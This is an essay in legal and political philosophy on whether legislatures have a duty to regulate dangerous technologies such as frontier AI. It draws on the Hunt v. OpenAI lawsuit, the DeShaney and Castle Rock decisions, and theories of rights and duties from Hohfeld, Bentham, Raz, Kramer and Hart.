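# The duty of legislatures to regulate dangerous technology where no individual has a right to protection

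## The question and the law that raises it

Legislatures pass laws to control dangerous technologies such as medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors. Constitutional lawyers and political philosophers disagree about whether a legislature can ever have a duty to pass such a law, rather than just being free to. Lawyers tend to look for a duty by looking for a claim-right, which is a right that another party act, or refrain from acting, for the holder's sake. On this view, if the state owes someone protection, that person has a claim-right to it. US courts have mostly found that individuals have no such right to protection from dangers that other private people create. That leaves open whether lawmakers have a duty anyway, and on what ground. The question has become practical with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because some of the people who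 build these models warn that they could cause a catastrophe.

### Hunt v. OpenAI

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer who lives in Hawaii, raised the question indirectly in May 2025. He asked a federal court to bar OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, from offering its products in the state until it could show that it had comprehensive safety measures in place.

Before he sued OpenAI, Hunt wrote in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he had worked with state legislators for two years on bills to create an Office of AI Safety and to adopt the precautionary principle, under which regulators act before a harm has appeared. The bills died early. His complaint also cited Congress's failure to pass any meaningful law on AI safety. MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025) quotes the company's argument that his grievances were policy issues, which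 a court could settle only by weighing the competing interests of the whole society. OpenAI also invoked the political question doctrine, under which federal courts leave certain matters to the elected branches. By Hunt's account, the company argued that Congress and the president should deal with AI.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) on 17 September for lack of standing, the legal entitlement to bring a case. It expressly declined to decide the political question argument. Standing is one of the conditions that make a dispute justiciable, meaning that a court can decide it and enforce the decision. In a US federal court, a plaintiff must show an injury that is concrete, particular to him, and either actual or imminent. He must also show that the injury is fairly traceable to the defendant's conduct and that a ruling could remedy it.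 A plaintiff who wants an order against future harm must show that the harm is "certainly impending".

The court rejected Hunt's claim of injury because the harms were speculative, too general to be concrete, and not particular to him. It emphasized the verbs in his complaint, which said that jobs "could" face disruption and that AI systems "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture. He had also not shown how the risks would affect him differently from anyone else in Hawaii. Hunt answered that he had expert knowledge of AI safety and a long record of advocacy, which he said Hawaii's own Supreme Court accepts as enough. The court replied that the federal test is stricter and that expertise does not give a person a stake in the outcome. It quoted a California federal court that had dismissed a similar suit in 2024 and told the plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

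The court also doubted that an order against OpenAI would help, because other companies with comparable systems could go on operating in Hawaii. Hunt had cited *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court let a state challenge the federal environmental agency's failure to make rules on greenhouse gases, although it was unclear how much such rules would slow warming. The Hawaii court distinguished that case because Congress had authorised that kind of challenge by statute, and a litigant with a procedural right from Congress need not meet all the usual requirements for bringing a case. Hunt had no such statute. Lawmakers' inaction therefore hurt him in two ways. They had written no safety rules for OpenAI to break, and they had given him no procedural right that might have made it easier to bring his case.

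The court permanently dismissed Hunt's claim against OpenAI under Hawaii's "public trust" doctrine, the constitutional requirement that the state conserve and protect its natural resources. It held that the doctrine concerns the duties of the state and its agencies, so nobody can use it to sue a private company. The court let Hunt amend his other claims, and he did. Mealey's' *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025) reports that the company argued again in October that he alleged only possible future harms.

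The court found only that this plaintiff, on these allegations, could not bring the case in a federal court. It did not find that OpenAI's products are safe or that people lack a right to safety from them. Public officers can sue on a different basis. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes the public nuisance claim that California's attorney general filed in state court in November 2026.

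### Why the US Constitution gives no general right to protection

Hunt sued a company. If he had sued the government for failing to protect him, he would have faced an older rule from the U.S. Supreme Court's *DeShaney v. Winnebago Cty. Soc. Servs. Dept* (1989).

Joshua DeShaney lived with his father in Wisconsin. County officials first heard in January 1982 that the father hit him. A year later a hospital admitted the boy with bruises, and a court placed him in the hospital's temporary custody. A county team found too little evidence of abuse to keep him there, and he went home. A caseworker then visited every month, recorded suspicious injuries on his head, and did nothing more. In March 1984 the father beat Joshua, who was four, into a coma. Joshua survived with severe and permanent brain damage. He and his mother sued the county's social services department and several of its staff under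 the Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars states from depriving a person of life, liberty or property without due process of law.

In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Joshua DeShaney and his mother, who had sued the county for failing to protect him from his father's violence. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment limits what the state itself may do and does not guarantee a minimum level of safety. Its purpose was to protect people from the state, and the framers left the extent to which the state should protect people from each other to "the democratic political processes". If the state owes no protective service, he reasoned, it cannot be liable under the clause for an injury that the service would have prevented. Rehnquist also noted that if the social workers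 had taken Joshua away too soon, the father could have accused them of violating the same clause. Regulating technology raises a similar problem, because a law that protects some people nearly always restrains others.

Even Justice William Brennan, who wrote the main dissent, accepted that the clause may well create no general right to basic government services. But he argued that Wisconsin had acted, by setting up a system that sent every report of child abuse to one department. Neighbours, doctors and police officers made their reports and considered their part done, so when the department failed to act, Joshua may have been worse off than if there had been no system. This is a serious argument about Joshua's case, but it depends on an existing programme that displaces other help. It offers little to someone whose complaint is that the legislature never set up a programme.

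The rule has exceptions. When the state holds someone against his will, in a prison or a psychiatric hospital, it must see to his basic needs and reasonable safety, because it has taken away his ability to look after himself. The lower courts have developed a further exception, the state-created danger doctrine, which is consistent with Rehnquist's observation that the state "played no part" in creating the dangers Joshua faced. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit said in *Sonia Melendez v. City of Grand Island* (2026) that a state that creates the danger must protect against it, and is liable for conduct that shocks the conscience. In *Amanda Rakes v. Jonathan Roederer*, for example, a case from the federal appeals court in Chicago, a woman's estate brought such a claim, alleging that police officers had told her that the man she lived with would be held at a hospital. Nobody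 held him, and he came home, shot her and then shot himself.

The state-created danger doctrine is unsettled. The Fifth Circuit declined to adopt it in 2023, and a sceptical judge on the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (2023) complained that the courts that do accept it disagree about how to apply it. In October 2025 the Supreme Court turned down a case that could have settled the matter, according to SCOTUSblog's *Estate of Te'Juan Johnson v. Rakes* (2025). Plaintiffs whose cases resemble Joshua's still lose. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Wright v. Shumate* (2026) describes a July 2026 case in which a father sued a child welfare agency over his son's death, invoked the doctrine, and lost on appeal.

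None of this is of much help to a person who fears a product that a private company built and the government merely allowed. The government has not locked that person up, and permitting a danger does not usually count as creating it, though a government that commissioned the product would be in a weaker position. Rehnquist noted that a state may not selectively withhold protection from disfavoured minorities, but that rule concerns equal treatment and does not apply where the state leaves everyone equally unprotected.

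### A duty that gives nobody an entitlement

*DeShaney* left open whether a person in danger has a right to protection when a legislature has ordered officials to provide it, in words that sound mandatory. The U.S. Supreme Court considered such an order in *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005).

Jessica Gonzales, who lived in Castle Rock, Colorado, had a restraining order against her estranged husband. A notice to the police on the back of the order, which followed a state statute, provided that officers "shall use every reasonable means" to enforce it and shall arrest a violator or seek a warrant. One evening in June 1999, the husband took their three daughters, aged 10, 9 and 7, from outside the house. By her account, which the Court assumed to be true, Gonzales called the police repeatedly from 7:30 p.m. They told her to wait until 10 p.m., and later until midnight. Shortly before 1 a.m. she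 went to the station, where an officer took her report and then went to dinner. At about 3:20 a.m. the husband drove to the station and opened fire. The police killed him and found the girls dead in his truck.

Gonzales argued that the statute entitled her to enforcement, and that this entitlement was property the town had taken from her without due process. The Court rejected this by seven votes to two. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, doubted that the statute made enforcement mandatory, given the long tradition of police discretion, and that an interest in having someone else arrested could count as property. More generally, he reasoned that even if the police had no choice, Gonzales would not necessarily have a right to their action, because making officials' actions obligatory "can serve various legitimate ends" other than benefiting a particular class of people. He wrote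 that criminal law ordinarily serves the public, not only the victim.

This passage matters more here than the result, because a majority of the Supreme Court treated it as unremarkable that officials might have a binding duty to protect people who have no right to demand that they perform it. The passage was an alternative ground for the decision, and it concerned police officers, whom a statute can bind. Whether anything can bind the legislators who write the statutes is a harder question. Still, anyone who thinks a duty to protect is impossible without a matching right has to explain why Scalia was wrong.

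The Court also ended both decisions by noting that the people of Wisconsin and Colorado could create enforceable rights to protection by passing ordinary laws. It did not have to consider in either case whether their legislators had a duty to do so.

### What "no right" can mean

In a hypothetical country of 100 million people, a technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing one million people at random. The expected number of deaths is 1,000 a year. Each person's risk of dying this way is 1 in 100,000 a year, because the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and would kill 1 in 100 people. In nearly every year, the technology kills nobody. The country has about a 99% chance of getting through a decade without the disaster, and about a 93% chance of getting through seventy years.

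The claim that no individual in this country has a right to protection might mean that no court will enforce one. *DeShaney* supports that claim for US constitutional law, and *Hunt* suggests how a suit against the manufacturer would go. By the standard the Hawaii court applied, a 1 in 100,000 chance of death is far from "certainly impending", and the chance is the same for all 100 million people. But people can have moral rights, and a legislature might have a constitutional duty, that no judge will enforce. The legal philosopher Robin West criticises lawyers for focusing on rights so much that they neglect the question of what legislators must do.

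Neither Supreme Court decision supports the much bolder view that nobody has even a moral claim to protection. Both concern constitutional rights, and Rehnquist plainly thought that the boy had suffered a terrible wrong at his father's hands. The view still has some appeal here, because a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 looks too small for any one person to complain about, particularly someone who benefits from the technology. If that is true of each citizen, the legislature wrongs none of them by doing nothing, even though on average 1,000 people a year will die as a result.

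The statement can also mean that nobody can identify the right-holders. Before the disaster no one can name the million people who will die, and if it comes in sixty years, many of them have not yet been born. A factory whose fumes kill exactly 1,000 random people every year would cause the same expected deaths and expose each person to the same risk. But each year it would leave 1,000 bereaved families who know whom they have lost and can go to court. The technology leaves no bereaved families in a typical year, then perhaps a million at once, when it is too late for a court to prevent the disaster. Being unable to name the victims in advance does not show that they have no rights. One could say that each person exposed to the risk holds a right now, or that each victim will turn out to have held one.

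Arguments for a duty to regulate depend on what it means to say that no individual has a right to protection. If it means only that courts will not enforce such a right, the legislature's duty may still rest on ordinary moral rights. If it means that nobody knows who the victims will be, everyone at risk may have a right. A duty to protect, if there is one, must exist without any underlying right only if no one has a moral claim at all.

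A duty to legislate is more than a power to legislate. When Rehnquist wrote that a state may impose duties of protection on its agents "as it wishes", he was describing a power, and a legislature does not misuse a power merely by leaving it unused. A duty is also more than a good reason. In the country of 100 million, 1,000 expected deaths a year are an excellent reason to pass a law, but lawmakers might weigh those deaths against the cures the technology might bring, or against a full calendar and an approaching election, and decide that something else comes first. If they had only a reason to act, the worst criticism would be that they had judged badly. If they had a duty, the calendar and the election would be no excuse, and lawmakers who dropped the matter for those reasons would have done wrong, even though nobody could sue them and even if the disaster never came.

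## Duties that correspond to no one's right

Someone who thinks that a legislature cannot have a duty to protect people who have no right to protection could argue in three steps:

1. Every duty corresponds to a right that someone holds.
2. Nobody holds a right that the legislature pass a protective law.
3. So the legislature has no duty to pass one.

The conclusion follows from the two premises. If we grant the second premise, and also grant that no individual has even a moral claim to protection, the argument succeeds only if every duty corresponds to a right.

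### Hohfeld's pairing of claims and duties

Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal theorist who died in 1918, gave the idea that rights and duties come in pairs its modern form. He noticed that lawyers used the word "right" for four different things and reasoned badly when they confused them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* illustrates all four. Someone who finds a shell on a beach has a right to pick it up, meaning she has no duty to leave it there. An employee has a right to her wages, which is a claim on her employer. A ship's captain has a right to give orders, which is a power to impose duties on the crew. Americans have a right not to have Congress make them kneel before a cross every day, because Congress lacks the power to do it.

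The employee's claim is the one paired with a duty. A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. In Kramer's example from *Legal Rights and Moral Rights* (2025), if John has a claim that Mary pay him £100, then Mary owes John a duty to pay him £100, and vice versa. The claim and the duty are the same relation, much as York being north of London is the same fact as London being south of York.

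The definition covers only duties owed to somebody, not all duties. A duty owed to John gives John a claim almost by definition, but the example of John and Mary does nothing to establish the much broader assertion that every duty is owed to someone. The political philosopher Adina Preda, in *Matthew Kramer, Rights and Right-holding* (2026), a review of another of Kramer's books, finds no evidence in Hohfeld's text that he thought every duty has a matching claim-right. On her reading, he insisted only that claim-rights always go with directed duties, meaning duties owed to a particular party, and vice versa.

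A sceptic could stipulate that something counts as a duty only if it is owed to someone. Philosophers often stipulate meanings for "right" too. John Stuart Mill defined a right as a valid claim on society for protection, which suited his moral theory but doesn't match how people talk, since someone can coherently claim a right *not* to be protected by society. But if the sceptic defines "duty" this way, her argument shows only that the legislature owes no one a duty to act. The legislature might still be bound to act, though she would have to call this something other than a duty.

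### Bentham's public offences and Austin's absolute duties

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, described wrongs without identifiable victims more than a century before Hohfeld. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he sorted offences by whom they harm. Some harm "assignable" individuals, people one could name. Semi-public offences threaten unknown members of a neighbourhood or a class. Public offences are acts that ought to be offences because they threaten distant harm to "an unassignable indefinite multitude", even though no particular person seems more likely to suffer than any other. The technology in the hypothetical country of 100 million people closely fits this last description, because it puts everyone at equal risk.

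Bentham held that an act can harm a state only by harming one or more of the individuals in it. So a person can believe in wrongs against the public without thinking of the public as something over and above its members. But Bentham was classifying harms, and he said only that a legislator ought to prohibit certain acts. For a utilitarian, that may just mean that prohibiting them would have the best results.

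John Austin, who lectured on law in London around 1830 and drew heavily on Bentham, called a duty "relative" if it corresponds to another person's right and "absolute" if it corresponds to nobody's. His examples of absolute duties included duties towards the community at large, duties concerning animals and duties to oneself. He also thought that a sovereign could not hold legal rights against its own subjects, because a legal right requires a lawgiver above both the holder and the person bound. On his account, then, duties towards the community could not correspond to a legal right held by the state.

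A sceptic could say that Austin merely chose to use "duty" broadly, just as she chooses to use it narrowly. It helps, then, to look at cases where most people would agree that someone has a duty, and to ask whether anyone holds a corresponding right.

### Taxes, dogs and paintings

Suppose that a man in a country of 100 million people evades $10,000 in tax. If the loss falls evenly on everyone, each of his fellow citizens loses a hundredth of a cent. It would be strange for any of them to complain that he had wronged them personally, yet he plainly had a duty to pay. Kramer, the leading living defender of the view that every duty has a matching right, replies that the right belongs to the system of governance that imposed the tax. This is reasonable, because the tax authority can send the man a bill, take him to court or settle for less, much as a creditor can.

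So tax evasion isn't a good example of a duty without a right-holder. But Kramer's reply doesn't help the sceptic much. If a body such as the state can hold the right to a tax payment, one such as the state or the public might also hold a right to a protective law. The sceptic would have to show that no such body holds that right, and court decisions about what individuals can claim don't show this.

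Suppose that a man tortures his own dog in a locked cellar and nobody ever finds out. Whether his duty not to do this matches a right depends on whether dogs can have rights. Immanuel Kant thought that such a duty concerns the animal but that the man owes it to himself. Kramer (2024), in *Rights and Right-Holding*, includes most non-human animals among the beings that can hold claim-rights, though he excludes vermin such as cockroaches. Anyone who agrees with him about dogs will say that the dog has a right, so this example doesn't settle whether some duties correspond to no one's right.

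A better example comes from Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher who taught at Oxford. Someone who owns a Van Gogh is normally entitled to do what she likes with it. The blog post *Responsibilities that Do Not Derive from Rights* (2008) summarises his argument that she still ought not to destroy the painting, which many people would enjoy seeing, even though nobody has a right to its survival. Appealing to a right held by humanity seems to get things backwards, because we'd only say that humanity has a right to the painting if we already thought it was wrong to burn it. A better sceptical reply is that the owner who burns it behaves badly without breaking a duty, like a gifted musician who never practises.

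The duty to give to charity is harder to match with a right-holder. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry gives the example of affluent people, who have a moral duty to give away some of their money but do not owe this duty to any specific person. Most people think a very rich person who gives nothing does wrong, yet no charity or poor person can say the money was theirs. According to Preda, Kramer answers that the rich person owes the duty to the various charities as alternatives, to the system of governance if the law imposes it, and to himself. Preda thinks readers may find the duty to himself bizarre. She points out that demanding duties hardly seem to be in a person's interest, and that Hohfeld meant his relations to hold between two different parties.

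Her objection seems right to the extent that a right against oneself looks like a device for saving a theory. But even if Kramer is correct, the sceptic has a problem. If people can owe duties to themselves, a legislature might owe itself a duty to regulate a dangerous technology, even if nobody else has a right to that regulation. One can also always find a more remote right-holder, such as God. The University of Utah College of Law's *Correlativity of rights and duties* (2023) quotes the human rights lawyer Louis Henkin, who remarked that if every duty has a matching right, then in Judaism "the right must be said to be in God". Thomas Hobbes similarly thought that rulers answered to God alone for the safety of their people.

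### What rights are for

Philosophers who disagree about whether public duties have right-holders often disagree about what a right is. The two main accounts are the will theory and the interest theory.

According to the will theory, a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, the theory's best-known modern defender, called the right-holder "a small scale sovereign". If Mary promises to drive John to the airport, John's right consists in his control over whether to release her from the promise or hold her to it. An ordinary citizen has no such control over a legislature. She cannot, on her own, release it from a duty to regulate a technology that threatens 100 million people, and in the United States she usually can't enforce the duty either. So a will theorist can agree that she has no claim-right to a protective law.

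But a will theorist cannot also hold that every duty corresponds to a right. Babies can't waive or enforce anything, so on the will theory they have no claim-rights. The legal philosopher Neil MacCormick used this as an objection to the theory, since it seems obvious that babies have a right not to be tortured. A will theorist has to reply that adults have a duty not to torture babies even though no baby holds the matching right. Parents and prosecutors don't hold it either, because they can't give anyone permission to torture a baby. If every duty corresponded to a right, the will theory would imply that nobody has a duty not to torture babies, which is absurd.

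On the interest theory, rights protect the interests of the people who hold them. In *Legal Rights*, Raz (1984) says that a person has a right when one of her interests is a sufficient ground for holding someone else to a duty, and that a duty is *towards* a person only if it derives from her right. But he thinks some duties have other sources. The duty not to destroy the Van Gogh comes from the value of the painting, and he notes that people often don't regard a breach of a duty to the public at large as a violation of anyone's right. So Raz rejects the sceptic's first premise.

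Kramer accepts it, but he has a different view of what it takes to hold a right. He thinks a person holds the right that matches a duty if the duty inherently protects some aspect of her situation that is typically beneficial for a being like her, and if she is the kind of being that can hold rights. The word "inherently" rules out people who benefit by accident. If a lottery has a duty to pay a man his winnings, his wife may gain a great deal, but she has no right that the lottery pay him. The purpose of a duty to protect the public from a lethal technology is to keep people alive, so they don't benefit from it by accident. If the legislature has this duty, then every citizen seems to pass Kramer's test and hold a matching right.

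On Kramer's account, then, a person must know whether the duty exists before she can tell whether anyone has the right, so she can't infer the absence of a duty from the absence of a right. Michael Green, who reviewed the book for Jotwell in July 2026, accepts that Kramer's rights accompany our attempts to justify duties but "perform no work in them". Frydrych (2017), in *Rights Correlativity*, distinguishes the question of whether rights and duties always exist together from the question of whether one justifies the other. Kramer's pairing concerns only whether they exist together, but the sceptic's argument gets most of its appeal from the thought that a duty needs a right to justify it.

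A sceptic could accept Raz's idea that rights justify duties and add that nothing else can. That position is consistent, and some people find it attractive because it makes all of morality a matter of what we owe one another. But it is a substantive moral view that doesn't follow from Hohfeld's definitions or from any of the theories above, and its defenders would have to explain why a billionaire who gives nothing away breaks no duty.

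### One person's interest and everyone's

Raz's theory also suggests how a legislature could have a duty to protect people even though no individual has a right to protection. In the country of 100 million, each person has a real but small interest in avoiding a 1 in 100,000 chance of death this year. A law to control the technology would cost money, limit what its makers may do and delay its benefits for everyone. One person's interest is surely not enough to justify imposing all that on a whole society.

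Suppose that avoiding one expected death is worth $10 million, which is in the range that US agencies use when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Then each person's interest in avoiding a 1-in-100,000 annual risk of death is worth $100 a year. One person's $100 does not justify a law that costs $2 billion a year. But the interests of 100 million such people are together worth $10 billion a year, or 1,000 expected deaths at $10 million each. Everyone's interests together, but no single person's, therefore justify any law that eliminates the risk and costs between $100 and $10 billion a year.

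Nearly every law a legislature might consider costs more than $100 and so falls above the lower limit. Looking for an individual with a strong enough interest is therefore a bad way to find out whether the legislature has a duty. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz similarly found it hard to imagine a successful argument that others must provide a good for a whole society just because it would serve one person's interests.

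One problem with this cost-benefit calculation is that, for Raz, a duty excludes some competing reasons from consideration rather than simply outweighing them. Preda (2024), in *Interest-Based Rights, Peremptoriness, and Exclusionary Reasons*, explains that on his account an interest gives rise to a right only if the reason it provides has this "peremptory" character, and only if performing the duty would make a significant difference to that interest. The $10 billion gives lawmakers a very strong reason to act, but it does not follow that they must ignore their crowded calendar and the coming election. An argument for a duty must also explain why lawmakers in particular may not set that reason aside. The calculation does show that the weakness of each person's interest is no obstacle to a duty.

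The other problem is that the individual's interest may not be so small. A yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 adds up to about 1 in 1,400 over seventy years, and some philosophers think people have a right not to be exposed to such risks. If they are right, individuals have a claim, and there is no need to add together different people's interests.

Each citizen might also have a right to a protective law because the law would serve all the others. Raz similarly thought that a journalist has a right to protect his sources mainly because the public has an interest in an independent press. But Raz's definition of a right requires the holder's own interest to be sufficient to create it. The philosopher Frances Kamm objected that the journalist's interest isn't sufficient if the reason for his right is that it serves other people's interests. The two cases also differ, because the public gets its news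 through the protection of the journalist, while the same law protects all citizens from the technology at once, rather than protecting some by protecting another.

### Whether the public holds a right

If 100 million small interests can together justify a duty, the public as a whole might have a right to protection. Or the legislature might have an undirected duty, which is a duty owed to nobody.

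Under Raz's definition, a group has a collective right if its members' interests justify a duty, if they have these interests *as members of the group* in some public good, and if no single member's interest would be enough to justify the duty. Self-determination is the standard example. The 100 million people clearly meet the first and third conditions, but it isn't obvious that they have an interest in staying alive as members of a group. A person can only want her nation to govern itself as a member of that nation, whereas she'd want to survive even if she had nothing in common with the others at risk. If this is right, the public has no collective right to safety under Raz's definition, and the duty is undirected even though it exists for the sake of 100 million people.

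Another question is who would hold the right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* defines a group right as one that a group holds as a group, rather than one that its members hold separately. Preda distinguishes two versions in *Group rights and shared interests*. In one, the members hold the right jointly, so it can't bind any of them, because each would then hold a right against himself. Legislators are members of the public, so a right that the whole public holds jointly would seem unable to bind them. One could reply that the duty binds the legislature as an institution, and that a legislator who votes on a bill isn't acting as a private citizen.

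On the other version, the group is a separate entity, like a company, and can hold rights against its own members. But like a company, it needs someone to act for it. The public as an organised body is more or less the state, and in many countries the legislature is the main body that speaks for it. The public would then have to claim its right through the institution that owes the duty, although voters, public prosecutors or courts could perhaps speak for it instead.

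For many purposes it makes no difference which description is correct, because the legislature would have to pass the same law. It can matter when the law conflicts with someone else's rights. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared rights to trumps, which beat considerations that aren't rights, such as increasing the nation's wealth. This comparison might seem to favor the makers of a dangerous technology if they have a right to sell it and the public has no right to protection. But few people think that even serious rights beat everything else in all circumstances, and it's far from clear that there is a right to sell a product that kills an average of 1,000 people a year. The comparison is therefore a good reason to ask exactly which right the makers have.

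### "Owed to" and "regarding"

People often say that a legislature owes it to the public to keep people safe. They might mean that the duty concerns the public, as a museum guard has duties concerning the paintings but owes those duties to the museum. Or they might mean that the legislature owes the duty to the public, as Mary owes £100 to John.

In *Rights and Demands* (2024), Gilbert holds that owing someone an action means that person has the authority to demand it. Anyone can shout at a politician without having this authority. On her account, a legislature owes a protective law to the public only if the public has the authority to demand it.

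Whether a vote could cancel the duty depends on whom the legislature owes it to. Suppose that in the country of 100 million, 99 million people vote to leave the technology unregulated and one million vote against. If the legislature owes the duty to the public as a body, and the public can waive it, the vote presumably cancels the duty. If it owes the duty to each person separately, it is still bound to the million who refused, and since a single law protects everybody, it would probably have to pass the law anyway. If it owes the duty to nobody, nobody can waive it, though the vote might still be strong evidence about what people want, or might limit what a democratic legislature may legitimately do.

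Suppose that only adults can vote, and they vote to allow a technology that would also kill children. Many people would think that the legislature still has a duty to protect the children. People who think this can't say that the duty is owed only to voters. They have to say that it is owed to each person, including children, or that it is owed to no one.

Legal duties can be assigned more freely than moral ones. Cruft (2022) argues that lawmakers who create a duty can choose to whom it is owed, whatever interests it serves. They could provide that the state's duty to pay child benefits to parents is owed to the neighbours, or even to the village cat. If lawmakers can do that, it's hard to see why a constitution couldn't create a duty to legislate that is owed to nobody.

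### Whether a duty nobody can claim is only an ideal

One could object that an undirected duty to legislate is just an ideal. The philosopher Joel Feinberg described a right as something that a person can stand on and demand without embarrassment or shame. If no one can demand that the legislature perform its duty, or forgive it for failing to, then perhaps calling it a duty only means that it would be admirable for lawmakers to act, as it would be admirable for them to make the capital more beautiful.

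A breach of duty can be wrong without wronging anybody in particular. A rich person who gives nothing to charity does wrong, but he doesn't owe any particular charity an apology or compensation. Someone who breaks a directed duty wrongs a particular person, and normally owes that person an apology and perhaps compensation. If the legislature's duty is undirected, no citizen can complain of having been wronged by its failure to act. The failure is still wrong, and citizens can condemn it, as they can condemn the man who tortures his dog.

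The duty is also stricter than most because nobody can waive it. John can let Mary off her promise because it's raining or he has found another lift, but no one can release a legislature from an undirected duty to protect the public. By contrast, people can usually put off pursuing an ideal for fairly ordinary reasons. Nobody thinks lawmakers do wrong if they postpone beautifying the capital because an election is coming.

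The law also contains duties that no one can enforce, and lawyers do not regard them as mere ideals. Raz gives the example of a country's highest court, which the law permits to hear only certain appeals. If the court hears one outside those limits, nobody can take legal action to stop it. Raz adds that such duties are exceptions, and in a sense parasitic on the duties that people can enforce. His example leaves open whether a legal system could contain a duty with no sanction of any kind behind it.

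The objection does point to a real problem, because there may be nobody with the authority to say whether the duty has been performed. Mary knows that she has done her duty when John has his £100. If a legislature passes a weak law, or spends ten years studying the technology, it can insist that it has done what the duty requires, and no claimant can correct it. The police in Castle Rock at least had superiors who could give them orders, and a state legislature that could change the rules. A national legislature usually has no such superior, and it writes the rules itself.

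## Whether an assembly that makes the law can be bound to make it

If a legislature has no superior and can change any rule it dislikes, it is hard to see what could oblige it to pass a law. Jeremy Bentham thought nothing could, at least legally. He was replying to William Blackstone, who had written that the supreme power had a duty to make law.

### Blackstone's duty and Bentham's reply

Blackstone, in *Commentaries on the Law of England* (1765), held that every state contains a "supreme, irresistible, absolute, uncontrolled authority", and that whoever holds it has a right to make law. He added that the authority also has a duty to make law, because subjects have to conform to the will of the state and so need to know what it is. The state can't instruct every person separately about every act, so it must lay down general rules that tell each person what belongs to him, what he owes to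 others and how much of his natural liberty he keeps.

Blackstone thought that murder is wrong whether or not a statute forbids it, but that many other acts, such as exporting wool, are neither right nor wrong until the legislature decides. Engineers at a company that builds dangerous technology know without a statute that they shouldn't kill their customers, but they can't work out by moral reflection whether three months of safety tests are enough. If people can't know what to do until someone writes a rule, that is some reason to think someone has a duty to write it.

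Bentham attacked this part of Blackstone's book at length in 1776. He objected that the supreme power is the power to make laws, so a duty to make laws would be a duty to be what it already is. If Blackstone meant that the legislature must do everything it has a right to do, it would have to make laws on all subjects, which is a very odd duty. The most sensible thing Bentham could find in the passage was a duty to make existing laws widely known. He supported that warmly, but said that his own use of the word "duty" here was improper.

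He thought it improper because, on his account, a person has a legal duty to do something only if the law makes her liable to punishment for not doing it. If someone could lawfully punish the supreme lawmakers for failing to pass a statute, that person would be above them, and they wouldn't be supreme. So a supreme legislature can't have a legal duty to do anything, including make laws.

The answer depends on the command theory of law. Hart (1958) summarises the theory in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. It holds that a law is a general command, backed by a threat, from a person or group whom most people habitually obey and who habitually obeys nobody. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* explains that John Austin, who took the theory furthest, thought a sovereign can't be under legal constraint because no person or body can coerce itself. He therefore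 had to say that constitutional law isn't really law.

Bentham accepted that an express agreement could limit an otherwise supreme body, and gave the Swiss cantons and the German Empire as examples. Scholars still disagree about which limits he could consistently accept. *Hart, Bentham, and Constitutionalism* argues that he saw judicial review as a case of "conjunctive sovereignty", not as a legal limit on a supreme legislature.

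Bentham's complaint that Blackstone's duty is empty doesn't depend on the command theory. Even if a legislature can have duties, a duty "to make law" doesn't specify which laws to make. A duty to control a technology that kills an average of 1,000 people a year is much less open to this complaint because it has a subject and a purpose, though the legislature would still have a great deal to decide.

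### Lawmakers as holders of an office

Hart thought the command theory makes a legal system look like a gunman demanding money from a large number of people. It leaves out that legislators make law only when they follow accepted rules about how to make it. If 300 members of a 500-seat parliament agree over dinner that something should be illegal, it remains legal until they vote for a ban in parliament.

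In *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart imagines a king called Rex whose people habitually obey him. When Rex dies, nobody yet has a habit of obeying his son, so on the command theory the son's first order isn't law. In real monarchies such an order is law at once, because people already accept a rule about who succeeds. Hart saw no reason why a ruler whose power comes from an accepted rule shouldn't be bound by his own laws.

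Austin tried to save his command theory of law in democracies by treating the voters as the sovereign. Hart replied that most of the population would then be habitually obeying itself. He thought it made sense to say that people obey as private individuals and command as voters. But only rules can determine when people are acting as voters, so those rules can't be the voters' commands.

Hart's argument removes Bentham's reason for thinking a legal duty to legislate impossible, but it doesn't show that any legislature has one. The constitutional limits he discusses are mostly what he calls disabilities. For example, a constitution that protects people from imprisonment without trial can void a law that allows it without forbidding the king to pass that law. This doesn't help when a legislature fails to act, because there is no law to void.

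A legal duty to legislate depends on a different kind of rule, one that the country's officials accept as *requiring* the legislature to act. Such rules exist. For example, the US Constitution provides that Congress "shall call a Convention" to propose amendments if two-thirds of the state legislatures apply for one.

Some philosophers still defend the older view. *Law Is the Command of the Sovereign* argues that state coercion is part of the definition of law. If every legal duty also needs a threat behind it, which is a stronger claim, then lawmakers have no legal duty to act unless someone can penalise them for not acting.

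Legislators could have a moral duty to make a law even if they have no legal duty to. If two castaways agree to share their food and one eats it all at night, he has done wrong, though the island has no courts or police. John Austin described members of the House of Commons as trustees for their voters, and thought that only moral sanctions enforced the trust.

Bentham had a narrower idea of moral duty, which he thought came from the ill will of the public. He was reluctant to say that lawmakers had even a moral duty to pass a particular measure unless people generally supposed that the lawmakers thought it useful and feasible. This seems too lenient, because lawmakers could avoid the duty by never thinking about the subject. But lawmakers would still breach it if they were known to believe that a technology could kill a million people and that a law would prevent this, and did nothing.

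### Whose duty it is

In most countries, voters choose lawmakers every few years and rarely vote on a statute themselves. Even if the voters are the sovereign, as Austin thought, they don't have a duty to pass a law if they can't pass one, though they may have a duty to elect people who take the danger seriously.

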